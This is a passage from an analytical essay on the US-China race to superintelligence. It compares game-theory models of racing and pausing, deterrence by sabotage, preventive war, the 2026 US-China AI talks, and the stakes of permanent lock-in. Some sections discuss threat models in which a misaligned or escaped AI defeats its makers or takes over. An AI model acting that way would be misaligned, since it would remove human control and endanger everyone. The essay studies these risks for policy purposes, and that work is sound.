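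They expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is an improved version of an existing one, because everybody knows how to turn effort into progress. News that China has almost caught up would therefore be dangerous if developers can reach superintelligence by scaling up today's methods, but it should matter less if they need an unknown breakthrough.

This complicates the case for secrecy. If an American laboratory hides its progress, China may not learn that the race is close, but Chinese leaders may also imagine an American lead that doesn't exist and rush to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the Manhattan Project, during which American officials did not know how far Germany's bomb program had got.

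### When the lagging side gambles

A longer lead is always safer in the Δ/e formula, but not necessarily in the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). In that model, states choose between using a risky technology now and waiting until they know how to make it safer. A laggard that waits may catch up.

If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one. If the two sides are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard gambles while it is behind because waiting would probably mean losing. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the laggard can compete without gambling.

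Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of a year or two as a margin for safety. In this model, such a lead would help if it made China give up, or if China would accept an American victory. It might do harm if it left China desperate and still capable of winning. Nobody knows how long a lead would have that effect, and the answer presumably depends on how badly Chinese leaders expect to be treated if they lose. The same uncertainty applies to chip controls, which could leave China too far behind to compete or just far enough behind to gamble.

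Stafford and colleagues also found that making a risky technology safer can backfire, because a state that had been holding back may decide the technology is now safe enough to use. Economists call this risk compensation. Safety research therefore may not always make a race safer, though this effect need not cancel the benefit.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think restraint is hopeless often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. On this view, each government would race even if it were sure the other would stop, so a promise to stop would be worthless without enforcement.

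In a stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other won't. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Two governments in a stag hunt might still race out of mistrust, but each would stop if it had good evidence that the other had stopped.

In her 2022 essay on slowing down AI, Katja Grace questioned the arms-race comparison for a related reason: the prize could kill the winner. Whether that turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt depends on the numbers. Carlsmith's example can be worked through as a game. In it, the risk is 50% if one's own side rushes and wins, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

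If only one's own side rushes, the result is worth 0.5. If only the rival rushes, it is worth 0.4v. If neither rushes, and the resulting order is again valued halfway between the two sides' preferred orders, the result is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, or 0.45(1 + v). Carlsmith's three figures do not cover the case where both rush. If each side is then equally likely to win and the risk depends only on which side wins, the result is worth 0.25 + 0.2v.

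| | v = 0 | v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side rushes | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| Only one's own side rushes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both rush | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Only the rival rushes | 0 | 0.20 |

When v is 0, each side does better by rushing whatever its rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When v is 0.5, each side does better by matching its rival, whether that means rushing or holding back, which makes the game a stag hunt. The game changes from one type to the other where 0.5 = 0.45(1 + v), which is the threshold of about 0.11 mentioned earlier.

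Even in a stag hunt, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. With these figures, the chance must be above 22.5% when v is 0.8, 46% when v is 0.5, and 84% when v is 0.2. Hostility therefore makes an agreement harder to reach long before it turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, and it raises the standard of proof that inspectors would have to meet.

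The result depends heavily on how much safer it is to go slowly. If the risk with neither side rushing were 40% instead of 10%, holding back against a restrained rival would be better only for someone whose v is above about 0.67. If it were 50%, rushing alone would be better for anyone whose v is below 1. Two people who agree about China can disagree about which game this is because one thinks extra time would solve the alignment problem and the other doesn't.

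In Carlsmith's example the rival is slightly more dangerous. Now suppose the two sides are equally dangerous and the rival is certain to rush. If it runs alone, the risk is 50%. With a v of 0.8, staying out is worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. Joining gives even odds of winning, so the average value of a controlled victory rises to 0.9. Joining is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × 0.9 > 0.4,

which requires the total risk, p, to stay below about 55.6%.

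Joining therefore makes sense only if it adds no more than 5.6 percentage points of risk. It could easily add more, since two projects with independent risks of 50% would carry a total risk of 75%. Even if only the winner's system matters, a second competitor can lead the first to take fewer precautions, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Someone with a v of 0.2 could accept a total risk of up to 83.3%, so a hostile government might reasonably join a race that a less hostile one should stay out of.

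### When a government would choose to pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a government's own interests. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until people can build it safely.

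In this model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but gives the winner a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Pausing carries no risk. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing. A parameter σ, for technological uncertainty, adds luck.

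Depending on these values, the two states find themselves in one of four "strategic worlds":

| World | What happens |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both states race. |
| Trust | Both pause if each trusts the other, and otherwise both race. |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause. |

Trust is the stag hunt. Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma and cases in which one state is willing to pause but knows that the other is not.

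Each state has two thresholds for C. Above the first, it pauses if the other state pauses. Above the second, it pauses even if the other races. Writing r for the risk from racing and P for the other state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, the formulas are

C = (W/r) × (1 − exp(−r/σ)) × P − 1 for the first threshold, and

C = ((1 − r)W/r) × (exp(r/σ) − 1) × P − 1 for the second.

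For two equally capable states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a victory is good, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times as bad. Between those thresholds, the result depends on how much the states trust each other.

These numbers are easier to compare with the earlier ones if the payoff from catastrophe is 0. Adding C to every payoff and then dividing by 1 + C does this without changing anyone's choices, and makes v equal to 1 − W/(1 + C). The formulas then give the following ranges of v, with σ still at 0.1 and the lead measured in the same units as safety.

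| Frontrunner's lead | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.61 | 0.61 to 0.90 | none | above 0.90 |
| 0.1 | below 0.74 | 0.74 to 0.81 | none | above 0.81 |
| 0.2 | below 0.57 | none | 0.57 to 0.78 | above 0.78 |

A small lead makes a race harder to avoid than no lead, because the laggard is likely to lose if both states pause and so has more to gain from racing. With a larger lead, the frontrunner is secure enough to pause alone, even though the laggard may keep racing. Stafford and colleagues also found that a laggard could be dangerous when it was still capable of winning.

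The conversion also shows that the model of Armstrong and colleagues already allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing to a rival, which is what a low e means. Roussel and colleagues say that allowing this is how they go beyond the older model. What is new in their paper is that each state chooses between two policies instead of adjusting its safety level gradually, which produces the Trust and Subversion worlds.

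Greater technological uncertainty makes pausing more attractive, because states are less tempted to cut corners when doing so may not change who wins. If σ is 0.2 and the states are equally capable, the two thresholds for C fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

The 15% risk is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers, and the results depend heavily on it. At a 50% risk, two equally capable states would be in the Trust world at almost any v, from 0 to about 0.99. Both would want to pause together, but they would almost never be willing to pause alone, because the model also assumes that a more reckless racer gets a bigger boost in speed.

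The model also assumes that if both states pause under the "moratorium", one of them still wins and builds superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe. The paper therefore compares a race with a slower, perfectly safe contest. A real moratorium would delay the benefits for everyone, and a real slow project would carry some risk. Adding either the delay or the risk to the model would make pausing less attractive.

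Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving towards a pause because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park and the new government safety institutes. These are reasonable evidence that concern had spread by 2025, but they don't show what value of C the American or Chinese government would use. An official can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk and still think that losing the race would be worse.

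### A race among three companies

Competition within a country could use up its lead over a foreign rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing through a "takeoff" period. This period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each of the three laboratories decides what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. The faster a laboratory goes, the less safety knowledge it has accumulated when it reaches each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the future profits of all three. If there is no catastrophe, every laboratory keeps an ordinary business, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as that business. A losing laboratory therefore gets a quarter of what the winner gets, so v is 0.25. Arriving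 a year earlier multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival to the prize by 2.5.

| Scenario | Compute spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
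| Two laboratories race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The laboratories as a group would profit most from the common rule in the third row. They would all prefer it to the race, but each would gain by breaking it.

A laboratory measures the benefit of one more month of delay by the fall in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. Under the common rule, the delay is worthwhile if cumulative hazard falls by at least 0.0025. A racing laboratory requires a fall of about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of that, 0.0025 makes up for waiting for its profits, 0.005 arises because it counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 0.075 makes up for a worse chance at the prize.

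Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 75% is not a result of the model. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose to spend half their compute on capabilities. The model adds an estimate of how much a common rule could lower the risk from that starting point.

Because 75% is at the high end of expert opinion, Gan repeated the calculation with a starting risk of 25%. The common rule still reduces the risk greatly, to 3.8%, but the gap between racing and coordinating shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The prize also matters less, since removing it closes 69% of the gap instead of 91%. If each laboratory is first made to count all the danger it adds, removing the prize accounts for only 39% of the gap in the original calculation and 20% in the new one.

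If one laboratory alone slows to the pace the common rule would set, its two rivals cut their capability spending from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A common rule would reduce the risk by nearly four times as much.

Laboratories respond to better safety research by going faster, which offsets some of its benefit. When Gan made safety research 25% more productive in the model, the risk would have fallen from 75% to 63% at the original pace, but the laboratories sped up and it fell only to 66%. Stafford and colleagues described this kind of risk compensation, which here removes about a quarter of the benefit rather than reversing it.

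The model includes no foreign countries, so it can't show who would win a race between America and China. It does show that beating China would not be enough to make American companies careful, since they would still be racing each other. The fourth row of the table gives a rough idea of how much a one-year lead might reduce the risk if the American government used it to slow all three laboratories together. The risk would fall substantially, from 75% to 47%, but would still be appalling.

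The very low risk under a common rule depends on the optimistic assumption that safety knowledge grows at a steady monthly rate even while the AI models barely improve. A laboratory can therefore learn how to control a future system without having a similar one to study. If waiting taught nobody anything, slowing down would only prolong the dangerous period, so a racing laboratory would not do it and a common rule would not require it. Gan also leaves out any danger after the takeoff ends.

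### Assumptions about the race itself

In most of these models, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser can cause one too. When the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's and neither side knows its own capability, the safety level each side chooses falls by half if e is 1, unless it was already at the maximum, and by a quarter if e is 0.5. It falls because each side's precautions still slow it down just as much but now control only part of the risk. Two governments building superintelligence in parallel could easily be in this position, so models in which only the winner counts may underestimate the danger.

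The models also differ on the effects of secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safest when they knew nothing, but in their model the teams choose once and never try to make a deal. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide over time how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to maintain. Ignorance may therefore be useful when agreement is impossible, but when the sides could agree, each needs to know what the other is doing. In Gan's own model, laboratories that immediately publish every discovery slow to the pace of the common rule because none can get ahead, though foreign rivals could read the discoveries too.

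The models also simplify by treating each country as a single player that calculates its interests. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president has to win elections, which can favour decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. Decision-makers may also disagree about the risk. A government that thinks alignment is easy will race when a worried one would pause, even if both have the same v.

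Nobody has fitted these models to the behaviour of the American and Chinese governments. Watching the two countries race would not reveal which game they are playing, because both sides race in a prisoner's dilemma and can also race in a stag hunt if neither trusts the other. To tell the two games apart, we would need to know what each government would do if it were convinced that the other had stopped.

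## Strategic arguments about war, dominance and restraint

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a rational government would stop racing if it were convinced that its rival had stopped. They accept the assumptions about superintelligence that people such as Aschenbrenner use to argue for a race, and ask what else would follow from them. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a similar programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that at least equals people at all mental tasks.

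### How a decisive weapon becomes a trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing depends on two assumptions. Superintelligence must give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments must understand this and care above all about their own survival. The military assumption is demanding because it requires the system's abilities to improve so suddenly that a rival's own project can't keep up. The system must also protect its owner from nuclear retaliation, because no country can dictate terms to an opponent that can still destroy its cities.

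If all this is true, China has a strong reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. It would target data centres and chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles. Chinese leaders might hope to keep such a war limited, since America would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange.

If the project survived, America would still have to control what it had built. An AI able to defeat the Chinese armed forces and every competing AI could also defeat its makers. The sudden improvement that gave it this power would leave its makers little time to develop new methods of control, and a race would push them to spend that time on capabilities instead. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over China, which could end American democracy.

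Katzke and Futerman argue that someone who believes AI would give the winner a decisive advantage should rate the danger of losing control higher than someone who doesn't, though they do not estimate the chance of it happening. They are clearly right that a loss of control would be worse in that case. It is less certain that it would be more likely, because a country could also pull ahead gradually over several years and have more time for safety. They reply that rivals would see a slow victory coming and would copy the technology or intervene.

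### Would the rival notice, and would it attack?

America could race without a serious risk of war if China did not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then China would not be racing and America would have no rival to beat. America could also try to avoid war by hiding its project, though Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could conceal so much electricity use, construction and hiring. China would have less reason to attack if it believed it had a good chance of winning, but the race would then be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety.

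China may be leaving American data centres alone partly because it believes it can still catch up. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that America is ahead but that China is close enough to think it can catch up. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a much longer American lead would provide the safety margin Aschenbrenner wanted but also remove this reason for China's restraint.

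They see a similar problem with espionage. If China can steal American models, America will gain no lead. If it can't, it has more reason to attack. Tight security would also concentrate the project in a few places, making it easier to bomb. The dilemma isn't absolute, since spies might steal enough to leave China hope of catching up while America stayed a few months ahead.

The argument is weakest on the timing of the attack. Satellite images of a data centre wouldn't reveal an improved algorithm, and the sudden jump that would make superintelligence decisive would also give very little warning. To stop it, China would have to bomb buildings that appeared to be serving ordinary customers, on the suspicion that an AI system inside them was about to become unbeatable.

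*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival's AI project. Leaders who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss the idea as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the project, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless activity. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than accept a dangerous shift in power. An attack would become more likely if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself. The two countries could also fight over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

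The paper also describes ways a race could lead to war without a planned attack. Governments can count missiles but can't reliably measure AI capability, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A country that feared for its nuclear weapons might let machines decide when to launch them. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon thinks fairly ordinary countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If he is right, the military case for racing fails too, but leaders who wrongly feared a first strike could still act hastily.

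Preventive war therefore seems possible but far from certain, even if one accepts the assumptions behind the race. Loss of control follows more directly from those assumptions, because it doesn't depend on what the Chinese government notices or is willing to do.

### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. This depends on their assumption that governments want security rather than dominance. A government that only wants to survive has no reason to build superintelligence if its rival has none, because building it would only add danger. A government that wants to run the world might build it even if its rival had stopped. Beijing cannot easily tell which kind of government it faces, especially when prominent Americans hope for an "eternal 1991".

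Even two governments that only want security would need some trust. Katzke and Futerman say that inspections could be far from perfect, because a race is so much worse than joint restraint. A simple calculation shows when this is true. Suppose a government values its survival as an independent state at 1, and catastrophe, ruinous war and subjection to its rival all at 0. Racing carries a probability p of disaster, whether one side races or both do, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival is also holding back is above

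(1 − p)/(1 + p).

| Risk of disaster from racing | How sure a government must be of its rival's restraint |
|---|---|
| 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 11% |

The payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's illustration also imply a threshold of about 11%. A government that already thought a race would probably end in disaster would therefore accept weak inspections, but one that put the risk at 10% would want much better evidence. The second government is also the one most likely to be racing.

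In another of their examples, an American government believes that its superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control. It also believes that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. It therefore goes ahead. An agreement would change its mind only if it made the government more than 90% sure that China was not building one.

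### The costs of hurrying

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also begin *Against racing to AGI* (2025) by granting most of the case for a race. They argue that racing would still be against the interests of the country likely to win, because it adds more danger than its advocates admit.

They list several possible catastrophes. A misaligned AI could take over, or a small group could use an obedient one to seize power. Fear of losing could cause a war. Rapid change could disrupt one institution after another until society broke down, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions that they no longer governed themselves. Solving alignment would directly prevent only the takeover by a misaligned AI. Addressing the other dangers also requires laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time to create however quickly the models improve. A country that avoided all of these disasters with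 its first AGI could still suffer one later with a more capable system.

Racing also makes safety research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple picture from Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its systems stay below the level of ability that it knows how to control. Tests can show that the next system will cross that level, but that helps little if the developer feels unable to stop. This is a problem for the many advocates of racing who rely on safety research to keep the race safe.

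The two philosophers also point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Advocates of speed reply that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants. How much a race harms safety research then depends on how quickly researchers learn from each model. If they discover most of what a model can teach them in the first few weeks, halving its time at the frontier loses much less than half of what they would have learned. The advocates' reply does not apply to treaties and legislation, because a better model does not make a parliament trust a foreign government.

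Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table of payoffs to show the effect of their arguments. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They first lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1 to reflect the extra danger, which still leaves a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that the winner would achieve lasting dominance.

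The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on these numbers it is still never the worse choice. Racing does as well as restraint if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0). A government would therefore have no reason to choose restraint unless its choice affected the rival's.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an American race could persuade Chinese leaders that they had to race too, which would make the fear of a Chinese project come true. They take no position on what America should do if China were certain to race whatever America did, as many advocates of racing believe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they wrote with Matthew Rendall, finds no clear public sign that China is trying to beat America to superintelligence. It also notes that Washington has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful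 H200 chips to China, which a government fully committed to a race would be unlikely to do. These findings are a reason to doubt that a race is inevitable, although a secret Chinese programme would also leave few public signs.

### Whether being first would last

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest thinking of AI development as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might easily defeat a country at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29, although people often imagine that some level of AI will dominate everything below it. The outcome would then depend on how far ahead the leader is when its AI becomes militarily important, and being first may not be enough.

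Several things could keep the gap small. A follower can distill the leader's model or steal it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, where level 5 means resisting the best-resourced state hackers. A follower could also sabotage the leader's data centres. Even without interference, the leader would need factories to turn its designs into large numbers of weapons, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software.

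The best reply is that AI might rapidly improve itself, an exception that Arbel and Tokson allow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may happen, but they point out that it would be the hardest kind of AI development to control, and a country that loses control of its AI has no advantage over anyone.

Winning matters less if an early lead would not last. Suppose a person would put v at 0.2 if the first country to build superintelligence dominated the world permanently, but gives permanent dominance only a one-in-four chance. Otherwise, they expect the other country to catch up and the world to turn out as well as if their own side had won. Their v for a Chinese victory is then 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.8. If a Chinese system would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe, the highest risk they should accept from an American one falls from 90% to 60%.

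Doubt about dominance also weakens Katzke and Futerman's warnings. China would have less reason to attack a project it could later match, and an escaped AI would face other systems nearly as capable as itself. Someone with these doubts therefore has reason to expect less danger from a race as well as less benefit. Whoever held a temporary advantage could still do permanent damage by using it to start a war or seize power at home.

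### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival powers should deter each other from building superintelligence. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutually assured destruction of the Cold War. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the plan, countries would not try to build superintelligence because they would expect rivals to disrupt any project that came close, first with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres.

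The plan has the advantage of needing little trust. It builds on the logic of *The Manhattan Trap* and tries to keep the peace by threatening attack. But it works only if every government believes that its rivals would carry out the threat, and it gives governments a reason to act on bad intelligence. A government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a forbidden system there.

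Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to become more dangerous with time. As companies improve their defences, perhaps by using AI to find flaws, sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working, leaving missiles as the only threat. Better algorithms would also reduce the need for enormous data centres, leaving fewer obvious targets. They think deterrence deserves study as a way to buy time, especially in an emergency, but they can't tell whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would.

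### A lead without a rush

Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American policy of staying ahead in technology. The US government could support chipmaking, spread useful AI through the economy and the armed forces, and protect its laboratories without racing to build superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson favour something similar. If military strength depends mostly on how well a country uses AI across its industries, this policy would also keep most of the benefits worth winning.

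The policy would also make restraint safer. If China broke an agreement, a country with more chips and better engineers could resume work quickly. But China could see this and might regard the American stockpile as preparation for a sudden push to build superintelligence. The policy is hard to define, because companies improve their general-purpose models to sell them, and each improvement may bring superintelligence closer even if nobody in the government has decided to race.

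### Objections to agreed limits

Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic that compliance with an agreement could be checked. They think arms control for AI in general would fail, because armies and businesses use much the same software. They expect arms control for superintelligence to be easier, since nobody depends on it yet and building it with present methods would take the very largest data centres. Satellites can find these, and auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices on the chips could provide further evidence.

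Inspectors would still have to tell a superintelligence project from a company training its next product, even though both could use the same chips in the same building. A treaty would probably have to limit all very large training runs, including profitable ones, which would make it much less attractive to both governments. Inspections can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman propose reducing this risk by keeping large training runs in separate buildings from the computers that serve the armed forces. They admit that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips. Verification may therefore work for some years and then fail.

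Another objection is that the agreement might collapse after China had used the pause to build chip factories and learn from American research. America would then resume the race with a smaller lead. This would be a loss, because in Roussel and colleagues' model a small lead made a race harder to avoid than no lead at all. America could reduce the risk by keeping its restrictions on chip sales during the pause, but China would then have less reason to sign.

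Aschenbrenner hoped that a strong lead would bring China into negotiations, where America could insist on international safety rules. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that he seems to assume America could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. America would then have to intimidate the Chinese government or overthrow it with acceptable losses, and care about safety once it had won.

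A less ambitious version of his argument is easier to defend. A country that expects to lose has more to gain from a limit on both sides, so a longer American lead, well short of superintelligence, might make China more willing to negotiate. It might also make America less willing, because the side that expects to win gives up more by stopping. A bargain is most likely if the leader fears losing control of its own systems and the follower fears losing the race.

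### Washington and Beijing begin to talk

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for pacing, which means limiting how fast AI advances without halting it, and said this would require cooperation with China. He also called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world and asked America to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, asked about the essay, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China.

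This reading is partly fair. Amodei wants the restrictions so that the democracies have room to slow down, but to Beijing the combined proposal looks like an offer to freeze the current ranking. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety could look like while America denied China the most advanced chips. China can object to the restrictions and still take the danger seriously. The head of its security ministry had recently called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks.

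Less than two weeks after the essay appeared, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the American title does not mean the two countries are negotiating over superintelligence in the stricter sense.

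Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that he expected the two sides to warn each other about serious incidents and to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

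Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super". He gave no details of the rules or of when the two countries would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

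These steps could reduce the danger of war more than the danger of losing control of AI. A working incident channel would help a government tell an accident from an attack, and a promise to keep people in charge of weapons addresses the fear of automated launches, if both armies honor it. None of these steps limits how quickly either country develops AI. McGuire thought the modest results in September might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed.

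Sharing safety methods may be the easiest next step, because it would not require inspections or a treaty, and neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares this to America telling the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The main weakness is that making AI safer may encourage countries to use it sooner, as safer technology did in a model by Stafford and colleagues.

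The dispute over chips continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said after the meeting that he wanted China to buy only older chips, and that he would accept selling it none. He and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

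## How much the winner matters if humans keep control

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei compares selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then bragging that Boeing made the missile casings. The comparison only works if a Chinese victory would be terrible even with the Chinese government in full control of its AI, which means that v, the value of such a victory, must be low.

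Other people make arguments that imply a v close to 1, or even below 0. They disagree partly about what the Chinese Communist Party would do with superintelligence and partly about how bad that would be. Evidence could in principle settle the first question but not the second.

### Rule without consent

Amodei describes several ways AI could let dictators rule without the cooperation of soldiers, police officers or clerks. A swarm of armed drones could defeat an army or follow every citizen. AI could break into almost any computer, read everyone's messages and list the people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so. A personal AI assistant that had known someone for years could slowly change their opinions. Rulers could also consult AI as a "virtual Bismarck" on how best to use these tools.

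He puts the Party at the top of his list of possible abusers because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state. The government has already used AI to help repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in China's far west. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China and in the autocracies that buy its surveillance technology. Anthropic makes the same case more briefly in its 2028 scenarios, warning of "automated repression at scale".

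The surveillance is already happening, but the rest is a forecast, and some of the evidence for it is weak. Amodei infers from "AI psychosis" and people's attachment to AI girlfriends that much stronger AI could brainwash many people, perhaps most. Those cases show only that some people are vulnerable. Critics accuse Amodei's company of stoking fear to limit competition, according to The Decoder, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract.

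Amodei argues that nuclear weapons might not protect people outside China, because an attacker could use AI to find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda without any obvious moment at which to threaten a nuclear response. He thinks other defences, such as drones, would work only for countries whose AI is about as good as the attacker's. The Party would therefore need a big lead to rule the world, though it could use AI against its own citizens without any lead.

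This affects v, because a harm should count against a Chinese victory only if an American victory would prevent it. If America won and left the Chinese government alone, the Party could still build an AI police state at home, and more than a billion people might be no better off than if China had won. To prevent that, America would have to topple the Party or limit what it does, as Amodei hopes a coalition of democracies could. Someone who thinks America would do neither should raise their v and judge a Chinese victory mostly by how China would treat everyone else.

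### Why a bad government might last for ever

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could make institutions far more stable than past ones, which were made unstable by foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social change. To achieve this stability, a government would need a lasting, exact record of what its founders wanted, AI systems that reliably acted on that record, and enough power to stop invasions, revolts and accidents from interrupting those systems.

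Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares this to letting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, decide what the American Constitution means. The Chinese Communist Party could do the same with Xi Jinping. Death would no longer remove the people or ideas in charge, because digital minds do not age and could copy themselves exactly.

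The comparison also suggests how a permanent American order could go wrong. Madison owned slaves, and few Americans would want his opinions to bind them forever. A country's present values may therefore matter less than whether it would let later generations change them. Democracies have a better record of allowing change, since they replace their leaders regularly and have abolished some of their own worst institutions. But a superintelligent enforcer of the Constitution could end such change.

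How much v depends on how long the winner's order lasts varies with how much someone values future generations. Suppose a Chinese victory would make life half as good as an American one for a century, after which things would go equally well either way. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today and their children would put v at about 0.5. Someone who counts every future generation equally, and expects many thousands of years of them, would put it very close to 1. If the difference were permanent, both would put v at 0.5.

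Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* disputes the view that only extinction has truly lasting effects. It argues that institutions enforced by AGI are fairly likely to arise within our lifetimes and could shape the very long run. But nobody has built such an institution, and a permanent one would need AI that never drifted from its instructions. That is harder than keeping AI aligned for a limited time, so a government that controls its AI for ten years may still lose control later.

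### What the Party might do with a permanent victory

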